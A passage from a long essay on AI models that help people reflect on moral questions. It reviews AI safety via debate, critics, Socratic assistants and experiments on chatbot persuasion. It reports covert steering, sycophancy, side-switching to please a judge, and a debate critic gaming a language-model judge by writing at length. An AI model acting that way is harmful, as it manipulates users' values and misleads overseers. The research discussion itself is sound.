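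Competition between opposing parties is most valuable to someone who can't tell when information is being left out. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge and suspicion. When one side's loss is the other's gain, every fact that bears on the decision helps one of them, and that side has a reason to mention it. This is promising for moral reflection, since people rarely know what an assistant has omitted.

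But Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision maker is poorly informed or unsophisticated. Two charities may compete for the woman's money, for example, but both want her to give, so neither gains by asking who will pay for her mother's care. Even two directly opposed advocates can't bring out everything, because she has time to hear only four considerations.

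### AI safety via debate

The idea of having AI systems argue opposite sides comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed it as a way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one system's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hoped that systems trained this way would learn to be honest because honesty would win the debates.

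In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather. If both debaters are skilled, each has chosen the strongest reply available, so the outcome of this line of argument is evidence about the lines they did not pursue.

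Computer science offers an analogy for how much a weak judge could gain from hearing assistants argue opposite sides. In the analogy, the judge can quickly check a short argument about a question and then accept or reject the claim.

- **Alone:** she can settle only what H(q) settles.
- **With one adviser:** she accepts a claim if there is an argument x for which H(q, x) = 1.
- **With an opponent:** she accepts it if there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

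Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With one adviser, she can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check.

Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge can add, and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about one number, which the judge checks.

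This works because the parts add up and the judge can check the last step. Irving and colleagues point out that debate handles several lines of evidence perfectly when they combine by something as simple as addition, but may not in general. In the example of the tenth, the considerations do add up, but the last step would be to check a weight, and she can test a weight only by how strongly the consideration moves her.

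The method depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For moral reflection, the corresponding assumption is that false or weak arguments are easier to expose than to make. The debaters must also be about equally able, and the judge must be willing to give up a view she likes.

Researchers have doubted the central claim from the start. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether it holds outside subjects where statements are easy to check. Two years later, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) explains that a debater with the wrong answer can build an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent has no short reply. Irving and colleagues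 themselves thought it easy to doubt that debate would work for "complex moral questions", because people might not let anyone talk them out of mistaken moral sentiments.

### Advocates for and against the tenth

If each advocate gives the woman their two strongest considerations, S stays at 0, so she has a 50% chance of concluding that she must give a tenth, the same as if she had heard all ten considerations. This result doesn't require anyone to be impartial. The table shows how it changes with the circumstances.

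| Circumstances | S after two points a side | Chance of a yes | Chance after hearing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual ten considerations | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| The points in favour land 25% harder | 0.45 | 61% | 50% |
| Neither advocate thinks of her mother's care | 0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| She holds the money in trust (−5) | −4.2 | 1% | Under 1% |
| One consideration of 1.5 in favour, five of −0.4 against | 0.7 | 67% | 38% |

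In the second row, one advocate is better at arguing, so its two points count for 2.25 instead of 1.8. The woman has no obvious way to notice this. If the case for giving more moves her, that may be because it is the better case or because a better writer made it.

The last row is a problem even with perfectly matched advocates. The advocate for giving uses its only point, and the advocate against uses two of its five, so the woman never hears most of the case against. If each side could make up to three points, her chance of saying yes would be 57%. With four it would be 48%, and with five 38%. Like the rule of raising the strongest considerations, equal time is therefore unfair to a position that rests on many modest arguments. An advocate could reduce this unfairness by listing the points it had no time to make.

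A critic behaves differently because, like the rule of raising whatever is most likely to change her mind, it responds to where she starts. If she had thought only of her two original objections, a critic would take her from 23% to 65%. Two advocates sharing the same time, with one point each, would leave her at 27%, since they would treat the sides equally and ignore the objections she already had.

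The critic overshoots, but it could continue. If it then attacked her new inclination to give, using the two strongest objections she had not yet heard, she would fall to 31%. Further rounds would take her to 55%, 45% and finally 50%, once she had heard all ten considerations. If she has to stop early, her conclusion depends heavily on which round she stops after. Someone using a critic should probably not decide right after hearing its objections.

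### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments on AI debate use questions with known answers, so that researchers can count how often people end up right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent one, with 507 people across five conditions. The questions covered scientific and technical developments that few of them would know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers required each debater to keep a consistent position, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same one.

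People who read a debate improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is unlikely to be chance, but some of it may be a return towards the 50% that guessing would give, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with sources to cite, and participants could ask it questions.

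| Participants | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Sceptics were only slightly more accurate after a debate than after a session with one adviser, and the difference may be due to chance. Debate's clearest benefit was protecting people who were already right. Among those with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct answer into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

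When the single adviser argued against a person's initial answer, it changed their mind about half the time if that answer was correct and 75% of the time if it was wrong. Debate corrected a smaller share of wrong answers, from a third among people who had been confident to about three fifths among those who had not been. Someone who knew that their adviser was reliable might therefore do better without an opposing one. But people usually cannot know this, and an opposing adviser limits how badly an unreliable one can mislead them.

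Earlier results were mixed. Irving and colleagues used image-recognition software as the judge and gave it six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when they were chosen by two debaters who had each committed to a different digit. The first experiments with written text, in 2022, found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Later work with language models as judges found that, when the debaters had no such private information, debate had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly.

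Presentation can also sway people who judge a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. The researchers tested changes in argumentative style that they had screened for their power to sway language models. These changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. In the example of the tenth, a shift of that size from 50% would mean that one advocate's points landed about 19% harder, close to the 25% in the table.

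Length limits can remove the advantage an assistant gains by writing more. In preliminary trials for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a language model as the judge, the critic soon dominated by writing at great length, until the researchers limited how much it could write.

Full debates may also be longer than necessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes tests on code and logic in which removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit. The critique helped only if the critic was better at the task than the judge and the judge checked the critique instead of summarising it. These judges were also language models, but people may be just as tempted to accept a confident objection without checking it.

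### Questions without an answer key

Some of these results should carry over to the factual parts of a moral question. If one assistant exaggerates how many lives a donation saves, the opposing assistant can correct the figure. The opposing assistant can also expose a bad moral argument without knowing the right conclusion, for instance by showing that the argument uses "need" in two senses or that its principle would forbid something the user is sure is permissible.

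But much moral disagreement remains after both sides have done this. Her mother will probably need care, and the money could save lives. Both claims are true, so neither advocate can refute the other's, and she still has to decide how much each matters. In the experiments, people did better when they could tell which side was wrong. Here, perhaps neither side is wrong, and if one advocate still wins, it may be because it argued more skillfully. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also warns that tasks involving value judgments "may behave differently".

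Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate between AI models on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They first asked four models directly which side they took, and kept only questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. The four models, all now superseded, then debated one another, with a fifth model as judge.

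Every model was more persuasive when it argued for its own view. This matters most when a single assistant writes the case for each side, because it may unintentionally make one case more convincing. Quality ratings might not reveal the problem, because when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against a debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

Carro and colleagues also found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage in nearly every pairing. Simultaneous statements remove this advantage, although the deliberator still has to read one of them first. When the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge with opposing values, the model often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. A developer should therefore assign the sides, or at least withhold the deliberator's opinion from the advocates until they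 have committed to a side.

The judge in this experiment chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was debating and which side each debater took. The arguments may rarely have changed the judge's initial leaning, or one side may usually have had the better case. The researchers had no answer key, so they could not tell which. People's moral judgments after a debate would be equally hard to interpret.

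### A critic for radical disagreements

CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, is a critic made for moral questions. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* They intend it for subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, where people's positions are part of their identity and discussing them with opponents has become socially risky. They want users to understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds. They follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, may contain part of the truth, or may at least keep a correct belief from becoming a "dead dogma" that people hold out of habit.

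The user picks a topic from a list and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values and commitments it will not give up. A third agent plays that opponent, arguing with her while asking questions and trying to find where they disagree. For example, she might find that they disagree about what a policy would cause but agree about what matters. Other agents analyse the conversation for her afterwards.

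Writing the opponent's profile in advance is a sensible precaution against sycophancy. An agent that made up its position during the debate might soften it to please the user, or just state the opposite of whatever she said. The opening summary carries the same risks as any other summary an assistant writes of a person's views.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed what could go wrong. One worry, which the researchers call the "entrenchment paradox", is that a challenge may harden users' convictions, especially if it feels like an attack on who they are. Users may also treat the conversation as a contest. An opponent that never concedes encourages this, though one that concedes too easily doesn't really challenge them. Nobody has yet tested whether the tool clarifies people's values or hardens them.

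Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, provide some experimental evidence about moral discussion, though in groups. They asked 217 university students whether a driverless car that could save either its passenger or ten pedestrians should be programmed to save the passenger, save the pedestrians or leave the outcome to chance. The students answered alone, discussed it online for ten minutes in groups of three, and answered again. Some groups were all students, while in others GPT-5 secretly took the third place, either as a supportive teammate or as a contrarian that questioned what the others said.

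| Third member | Estimated chance that a student changed her answer | Share of claims with reasons or qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 17% | 76% |
| Supportive AI | 21% | 86% |
| Contrarian AI | 30% | 77% |

The differences in the middle column may well be due to chance. The plausible range for contrarian groups is 15% to 51%. A student's first answer predicted change much better than the type of teammate did, and students who had first chosen to leave the outcome to chance were the most likely to switch. The supportive AI raised the share of claims that students qualified or backed with reasons, but the contrarian AI did not.

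A contrarian AI may not be the best way to get people to reason carefully, even if it gives them more objections to answer. The study can't show whether being challenged hardens people's convictions, because it recorded whether students changed their answers, not how firmly they held them. Most students also didn't realise that a teammate was an AI, whereas a person who asks an assistant to argue against her knows it is one, and may find its objections less threatening or easier to dismiss.

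### What opposition leaves untouched

Someone has to choose the question and the two sides before the advocates begin. If the question is whether the woman must give a tenth, neither advocate gains much by suggesting that she give a hundredth, or an evening a week. If the sides were a tenth and a third, a tenth might look like the cautious choice. Likewise, advocates for and against reporting the colleague who padded expenses could argue at length without either suggesting a private talk.

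Irving and colleagues' original game partly avoids this because the debaters propose their own answers. Bob can say Bali because nobody has told him to argue against Alaska. An assistant could ask each advocate to propose the best option it can generate and then defend it. But the options would then depend on what the models generate, and an advocate that has information about the deliberator's leanings may pick whatever she is likely to accept.

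Someone also has to decide which opposing view the assistant will argue. With a user who supports more immigration, it could raise concerns about wages, national culture or the countries that emigrants leave. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that biases in language models may limit such assistants to a narrow range of moral outlooks, so that the user keeps hearing the same few and thinks she has heard the other side.

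Two advocates can also overlook the same point. The same model argued both sides in the human experiments by Carro and by Rahman. If both advocates overlook her mother's care, the advocate against giving uses its next best point, and the woman's chance of a yes is 60%, as the table shows. Neither has misled her, but neither can point out the omission. She may also be more confident than she would have been after an ordinary conversation, because she has watched two advocates try hard to defeat each other.

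Using two different models might fill some of these gaps, to the extent that their gaps differ. But one model may be better at debating than the other. In Carro and colleagues' debates about moral questions, OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time, and Irving and colleagues recommended two copies of one system to keep the debaters evenly matched. A developer can get some of both advantages by having two different models debate twice and switch sides the second time, but this gives the deliberator twice as much to read.

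## Letting the deliberator set the agenda

Someone has to choose the question that debating assistants discuss, and the deliberator is the obvious candidate. If she decides what to discuss and when to stop, an assistant has fewer opportunities to steer her. Designs that give her this control range from an assistant that only answers questions to one that mostly asks them.

### Why control of the agenda matters

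Some of the best-known evidence about agendas comes from committees. In the 1970s the economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine helped a flying club choose its new aircraft, and they arranged the questions put to a vote so that members would choose the fleet the two men preferred. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports their tests of the method on groups of volunteers. Each group chose one of several options by majority vote, and members earned different amounts depending on which option won. The agenda split the options into two sets, the group voted to keep one set, and the process was repeated until one option was left. Plott and Levine designed agendas to produce particular winners and usually succeeded, even though members had the same interests under every agenda.

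One person can be in a similar position if she cares about several things and her options rank differently on each. Suppose the woman is choosing between giving a tenth of her income, giving a hundredth, and volunteering one evening a week.

| What she cares about | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good it does for strangers | A tenth | A hundredth | An evening |
| How easily she could keep it up | A hundredth | An evening | A tenth |
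| Whether it feels like a real commitment | An evening | A tenth | A hundredth |

She compares two options at a time and keeps the one that does better on two of the three counts. By this rule, a tenth beats a hundredth, a hundredth beats an evening, and an evening beats a tenth, so whichever option she leaves until last will win. An assistant could steer her to a tenth by first asking whether she would rather give a hundredth or an evening, and mentioning the tenth only after she had chosen the hundredth.

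If the deliberator chooses the order herself, the assistant can't exploit it. But her conclusion still depends on where she started, and she may not notice. Setting the agenda therefore protects her much better against steering than against path dependence. She would have to make all three comparisons to discover that her preferences form a cycle.

### How much to leave to her

The most restrained assistant answers only what the deliberator asks. She can use it like a reference book, and she does all the moral thinking herself, but her conclusion is just as sensitive to what she hears. Depending on which two considerations she adds to her original two objections, her chance of saying yes can be anywhere from 7% to 65%, whether she or the assistant chooses them.

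An assistant can do more of the reasoning if it applies principles that the deliberator supplies. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) describes two such designs. In Savulescu and Maslen's design, the user ranks values from a list. In the one that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2018, she chooses among several versions of an adviser. Catholic experts, for example, might design one for people who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that requires in a particular case. The chosen adviser then works out what an ideal observer with the user's values would decide. This observer has all the non-moral facts, can picture everyone's situation at once and has no personal stake.

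This could be very useful to someone who is confident of her values but short of facts or time. Lara and Deckers object that she does not need to understand how the recommendation follows from her values, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. She can change her values at any time, but they doubt she will, especially if she thinks a reliable machine has approved the result. Savulescu and Maslen acknowledge that their system might encourage deference more than deeper reflection. If her principles conflict, as the woman's do about family and distant suffering, the adviser still has to decide how to balance them.

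Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant that questions the user's answer to a moral problem and leaves her to decide whether to revise it. The assistant would check her facts, ask what she means by unclear terms and point out errors in her logic. It would also tell her what the main ethical theories imply, warn her when tiredness or hunger might be affecting her judgment, and help her carry out her decision.

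An early teaching program presented the case of Dax Cowart, a man with severe burns who asked his doctors to stop treating him. It showed users interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer, and periodically asked whether the doctors should let him die. After each answer, it presented information and perspectives that might make the user reconsider. Users of such a program practise defending and revising a judgment, which they could later do without it.

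In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) develops the idea into an assistant called SocrAI. It is supposed to be neutral because it holds people to standards of good reasoning without assuming any answer to their moral questions. Yet some of the standards favour particular moral views. For example, Lara and Deckers consider someone who justifies one action by the happiness of everyone affected and another by respect for a person, whatever the consequences. They want the assistant to ask for a further criterion that makes these judgments coherent. Many philosophers think there are several basic moral principles and nothing more basic that ranks them. A user who agrees with them would have to answer a charge of inconsistency that a strict utilitarian would never face.

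The assistant would also prompt users to think more carefully when they depart significantly from common sense. This is often good advice, but it favors conventional views. Lara would also have users imagine how other people think and feel, and considers this exercise neutral because it does not require users to want to help those people. But someone still has to choose whom the woman imagines, the distant child or her own mother.

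Galatolo and colleagues complain that Lara and Deckers never specify what kinds of reasoning the assistant should produce. Lara accepts that many users will find the questioning unpleasant, and that it will appeal only to people who to some extent share Socrates' belief in an examined life.

### Questions can steer too

An assistant that only asks questions still chooses which ones to ask. "Who would pay for your mother's care?" brings up a consideration as effectively as a statement would. Questions can also steer someone without bringing up anything new. Suppose the woman has heard the two strongest considerations on each side, which leaves her with a 50% chance of saying yes. The assistant asks how sure she is that her mother will need care, and whether the drowning child argument demands more than a tenth, but asks nothing about the case for giving. If she then gives both objections a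 third less weight, her chance of saying yes rises to 65%. Both questions are fair, and to someone reading the transcript, the assistant would seem to be patiently helping her examine her beliefs.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and others tested a chatbot of roughly this kind. They recruited 53 people in Hong Kong, averaging about 23 years old, to rate how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant rated eight scenarios, and after each one talked to a chatbot for five minutes before rating it again. In four of the rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a chatbot discussed harmless topics, such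 as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

The instructions for the persuasive chatbot read much like a description of a Socratic assistant. It had to sound neutral and respectful, restate the person's reasons and end each reply with a question. To make someone's judgment stricter, it was to point to things like foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives. To make it more lenient, the chatbot was to bring up the pressures on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting things right. It had to make these points through questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was pushing.

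| Aim of the conversation | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgments | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgments | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The table covers people who returned after two weeks. Only 26 of them appear in the first row, because the others had not rated any of the relevant scenarios low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. The conversations had much less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence, but they did not ask them directly, and a study this small could easily miss a modest difference in the ratings of the chatbots.

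The harmless chats are also a weak comparison, because they were not about morality. The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and an ordinary discussion of the same scenario might also have made their judgments less extreme. Extreme first answers also tend to become more moderate when people answer again. The researchers checked for this drift and found none immediately after the harmless chats, but high ratings in those rounds did fall over the next two weeks. The evidence for an immediate effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lasting one. There is also little basis for the researchers' suggestion that the effect grew with time, since the ratings just after the conversations and two weeks later did not differ reliably.

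The chatbot also offered considerations and principles, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of questions. It shows that an assistant can sound neutral, ask open questions and never ask users to change their minds while pursuing a hidden aim. This is a problem for Lara's plan to let SocrAI learn from experience which strategies work. Lara thinks the plan is safe because the assistant's only goal is better reasoning, but a developer has to train it on something measurable. If the measure is how often users revise their first answer, SocrAI may learn to ask questions that unsettle people rather than ones that help them reason.

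### Deciding before hearing advice

She could also write down her view before the assistant says anything. She would then have a record of what she thought, and to influence her, the assistant would have to change an existing opinion instead of supplying the first one.

The closest evidence comes from *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation on moral advice from AI systems and people. In the first two of its four studies, participants got advice before deciding. When the dilemma was whether to sacrifice someone to save others, advice against doing harm influenced them, but advice to save the greater number had little effect. In everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice changed decisions. In the third study, participants got advice from an AI and a human at the same time. They usually followed the advice when both advisers agreed, and showed no general preference for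 the human when the advisers disagreed.

In the fourth study, 358 people recruited through a German university first chose between two options in each of four dilemmas, then read two sentences of advice attributed to ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and then chose again. When the advice opposed their first choice, about 15% switched. The rate was 13% for ChatGPT and 17% for the human, a difference that may be due to chance.

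| Advice against the first choice | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| Be altruistic | 30% |
| Put yourself first | 11% |
| Do not sacrifice anyone | 20% |
| Sacrifice one to save more | 9% |

In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff estimates that 3% to 7% of people changed their answer even when the advice supported it. Allowing for this, selfish advice barely moved people who had chosen the altruistic option, while altruistic advice moved many who had chosen the selfish one. Wolff suggests that advice works best when it gives people a respectable way to return to a social norm. People who had chosen the selfish option may also have been less sure of it, or may have wanted to look better to the researchers.

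The study cannot show whether deciding first reduces the effect of advice, because nobody in it received advice before deciding. Comparing it with the earlier studies would not answer this either, because they used different dilemmas and measures. Wolff cites research by Rebholz and Hütter in which people gave less weight to advice that came after they had made a judgment. This is a reason to expect deciding first to offer some protection, but the 15% who switched after two sentences show that it would be incomplete.

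Someone who holds on to her first answer also resists good arguments, not just manipulation, and people tend to give too little weight to advice that contradicts them. The woman might do better to write down a provisional answer, how sure she is of it, and what would change her mind. If she writes that she would give the tenth should her mother's care turn out to be affordable, she has committed herself to finding out whether it is, instead of to defending her answer.

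Participants in the fourth study were more likely to follow advice they rated as helpful. But they rated it at the same time as they gave their final answer, so some may have called the advice helpful because they had decided to follow it. Developers should therefore be cautious about using such ratings to judge whether an assistant has improved anyone's thinking.

### When the assistant follows her lead

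People can't ask about an option that hasn't occurred to them, such as talking privately with a colleague who padded expenses. They could ask the assistant for a list of options, but it would then be setting part of the agenda.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a choice can look like a person's own even when an AI system has shaped which futures seem realistic or worth wanting. The paper is a philosophical argument about careers and other major life decisions, not an experiment, but one of its points applies directly to moral reflection. Helping someone usually means helping her towards a goal, and a person who is still working out what matters to her may not have a settled one. Telling the assistant to follow her wishes then gives it little guidance.

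People may also use their control over the agenda to look for support for a view they already favor. Someone who asks "Isn't it unfair to expect ordinary people to fix poverty?" will probably get different considerations from someone who asks what she owes to the poor. Even a truthful assistant can reinforce the slant of the first question just by answering it, and a sycophantic one will reinforce it more.

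Two people who are nearly undecided, with S at 0.2 and −0.2, have a 55% and a 45% chance of answering yes. If each exchange with the assistant strengthens their current lean by a tenth, their chances after twenty exchanges are 79% and 21%. The assistant has pushed them far apart without favouring either answer on average. A developer who checked only whether users as a group were moving towards giving would miss this.

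Two studies from June 2026 examine how models respond to this sort of pressure. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. A scripted user described one of 200 dilemmas, gave a reason on each side and asked what to do. In some conversations, the user also said "I think I should" or "I think I should not" take the action.

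When the user stated a view, the models' judgments shifted towards it by up to 6.5% on average. Tennant and colleagues conclude that models adapt their reasons as well as their verdicts to the user, and call this "moral deliberative sycophancy". It is harder to notice than simple agreement, because each answer comes with a plausible argument and the user never sees the argument she would have received if she had leaned the other way. The models ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather, but their judgments changed in 13% to 22% of cases when the two reasons came in the opposite order, and in 10% to 24% when the user spread them over two messages. Some of these changes may be random, since models can give different answers to identical requests.

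The experiment exposes a weakness in letting the deliberator speak first. The researchers had the model elicit the user's view by asking, "Well, what do you think you should do?" A Socratic assistant would ask much the same thing, and the answer would give it a view to lean toward. The woman can avoid this by writing her view where the assistant can't read it. She could then ask for the main considerations on both sides, and reveal her view only when she wants the assistant to question it.

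Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked whether models can distinguish good pressure from bad. They gave nine mostly older models factual and moral questions, then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of wrong answers when the pressure pointed to the right one, and gave up 32% of right answers when it pointed to the wrong one. On moral questions, both figures were about 37%.

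The moral result may reflect the questions more than the models. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. If the models couldn't tell which answer the benchmark counted as right, they could hardly have resisted pressure selectively. The study also concerns experts and majorities, not the user's own opinion. Asking models to reason step by step made them yield more to both kinds of pressure, and telling them to judge independently made them yield less to both. Telling an assistant to stop agreeing with the user might similarly make it ignore her corrections about her own mother.

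### Assistants that protect beliefs

A person who sets the agenda can also choose the assistant, and some people will want one that protects the beliefs they already hold. This can be reasonable, as the example of the Catholic adviser shows. Someone who has thought about her faith and wants help living by it does not have to reconsider it every time she asks about lending her brother money. Giubilini and Savulescu also thought that users could weigh the Catholic perspective against others.

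Some assistants may make such comparisons rare. A close-knit religious or political group might use an assistant that teaches the group's children, recommends what to read, filters out hostile material and answers each doubt as it arises. Groups have long tried to do this, but it takes a lot of work, and their members meet outsiders anyway. An AI system could do much of it at any hour with little human effort. If a different assistant told a member that a central belief was false, she might conclude that the other assistant was unreliable.

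Careful reflection will make a person want to hear the best criticism of her views only if she cares more about reasoning well than about the views themselves. Many people would give up a general principle about evidence before they gave up their religion or their loyalty to a cause, and they may see a request to reflect further as a threat.

Commercial incentives could make such assistants more common. *Who's in Charge?* examined about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgments with its own or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects. A company that follows its users' ratings could therefore unintentionally build an assistant that settles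 moral questions for them or confirms what they already think.

Banning belief-protecting assistants would require a company or government to decide how much criticism of their own views people must hear. A more modest rule would let an assistant argue from whatever outlook the user chooses, but require it to tell her what it filters out and to answer truthfully when she asks what critics say. This would help a user who has begun to doubt her outlook, but it would do little for one who never asks, or for a child whose parents chose the assistant before she was old enough to know there were others.

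## Testing whether the assistant settled the outcome

An assistant that selects at random, argues both sides or follows the deliberator's agenda may still influence her more than its designer intended. To find out, the designer has to compare the conclusions people reach when the assistant makes different sets of choices. The assistant has settled the outcome if other equally reasonable choices would have led people to a different conclusion.

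### Five tests

The easiest test is to ask people their view before and after the conversation, and to do the same with a control group. Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agree that someone on their income must give a tenth. If ratings rise by a point among those who discussed giving with the assistant, and stay the same among those who discussed travel with it, the discussion of giving probably caused the rise. But some of the rise may come from thinking about the question, regardless of what the assistant said. *Thinking about Believing* reports that people moved towards evidence against their opinions after reflecting on it, with no AI involved. A better control group would therefore spend the same amount of time thinking about giving alone, without the assistant.

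Before-and-after ratings can't show whether a user learned something or was steered. Averages can also hide a large influence, because an unriggable random draw can determine what many individuals conclude without changing the average. A designer should therefore compare the spread of the ratings as well. Ratings also miss changes in people's reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared moral judgments by people and language models on 500 items and found that they often gave the same verdict for different reasons. A user might likewise keep her verdict but adopt the assistant's reasons for it.

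A more demanding test randomly assigns people to assistants with opposite leanings, as Lyu and colleagues did with their duty-based and utilitarian versions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold one of the two positions but not to persuade anyone. Compared with the control group, people ended about 0.96 points lower after talking to the "not far enough" version and 0.38 points higher after talking to the "too far" version.

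These results show how far an assistant could move people, but an ordinary assistant may move them less. Frantzi and colleagues also included a version with no assigned position, and it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The model may have leaned that way without being instructed to, or good arguments for that side may be easier to find.

To test whether order affects the conclusion, a researcher gives every group the same considerations in a different sequence and asks for a conclusion only at the end. If the groups reach different conclusions, those conclusions are path dependent. The test requires a script, because a live assistant adapts each reply to what came before, and the conversations would soon differ in more than order. The test cannot measure the effect of which considerations an assistant chooses to raise, since every group hears the same ones.

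Comparing the assistant with a process that uses no AI is harder, because someone has to choose the process. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, money or health. Some discussed them with a Gemini model that argued for one side, while the control group turned over cards that also favoured one side. The comparison therefore measures what conversation adds to one-sided material, but not the effect of the one-sidedness itself. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compares an AI dialogue with a writing task, which controls for the effort of putting an argument into words. A study of moral reflection might compare the assistant with a notebook, a printed list of the considerations the assistant raises, and a friend.

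Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds. Searching transcripts for warning signs therefore can't replace measuring what people conclude.

Following up with people weeks later is the hardest of the five, because some drop out and the effect may shrink. Lyu's and Teng's studies both followed up after two weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and about one in seven of the original participants were missing from the data. If a change lasts, people may have good reasons for it, or they may just remember what they answered. Fading is equally hard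 to interpret, because people forget good arguments too.

All these tests use conversations arranged by researchers. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, they had some people's chatbots covertly argue against their opinion on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations. Only 60% of the people with the covertly persuasive chatbot saw any mention of basic income, and even they seem to have moved much less than people in the open conversation.

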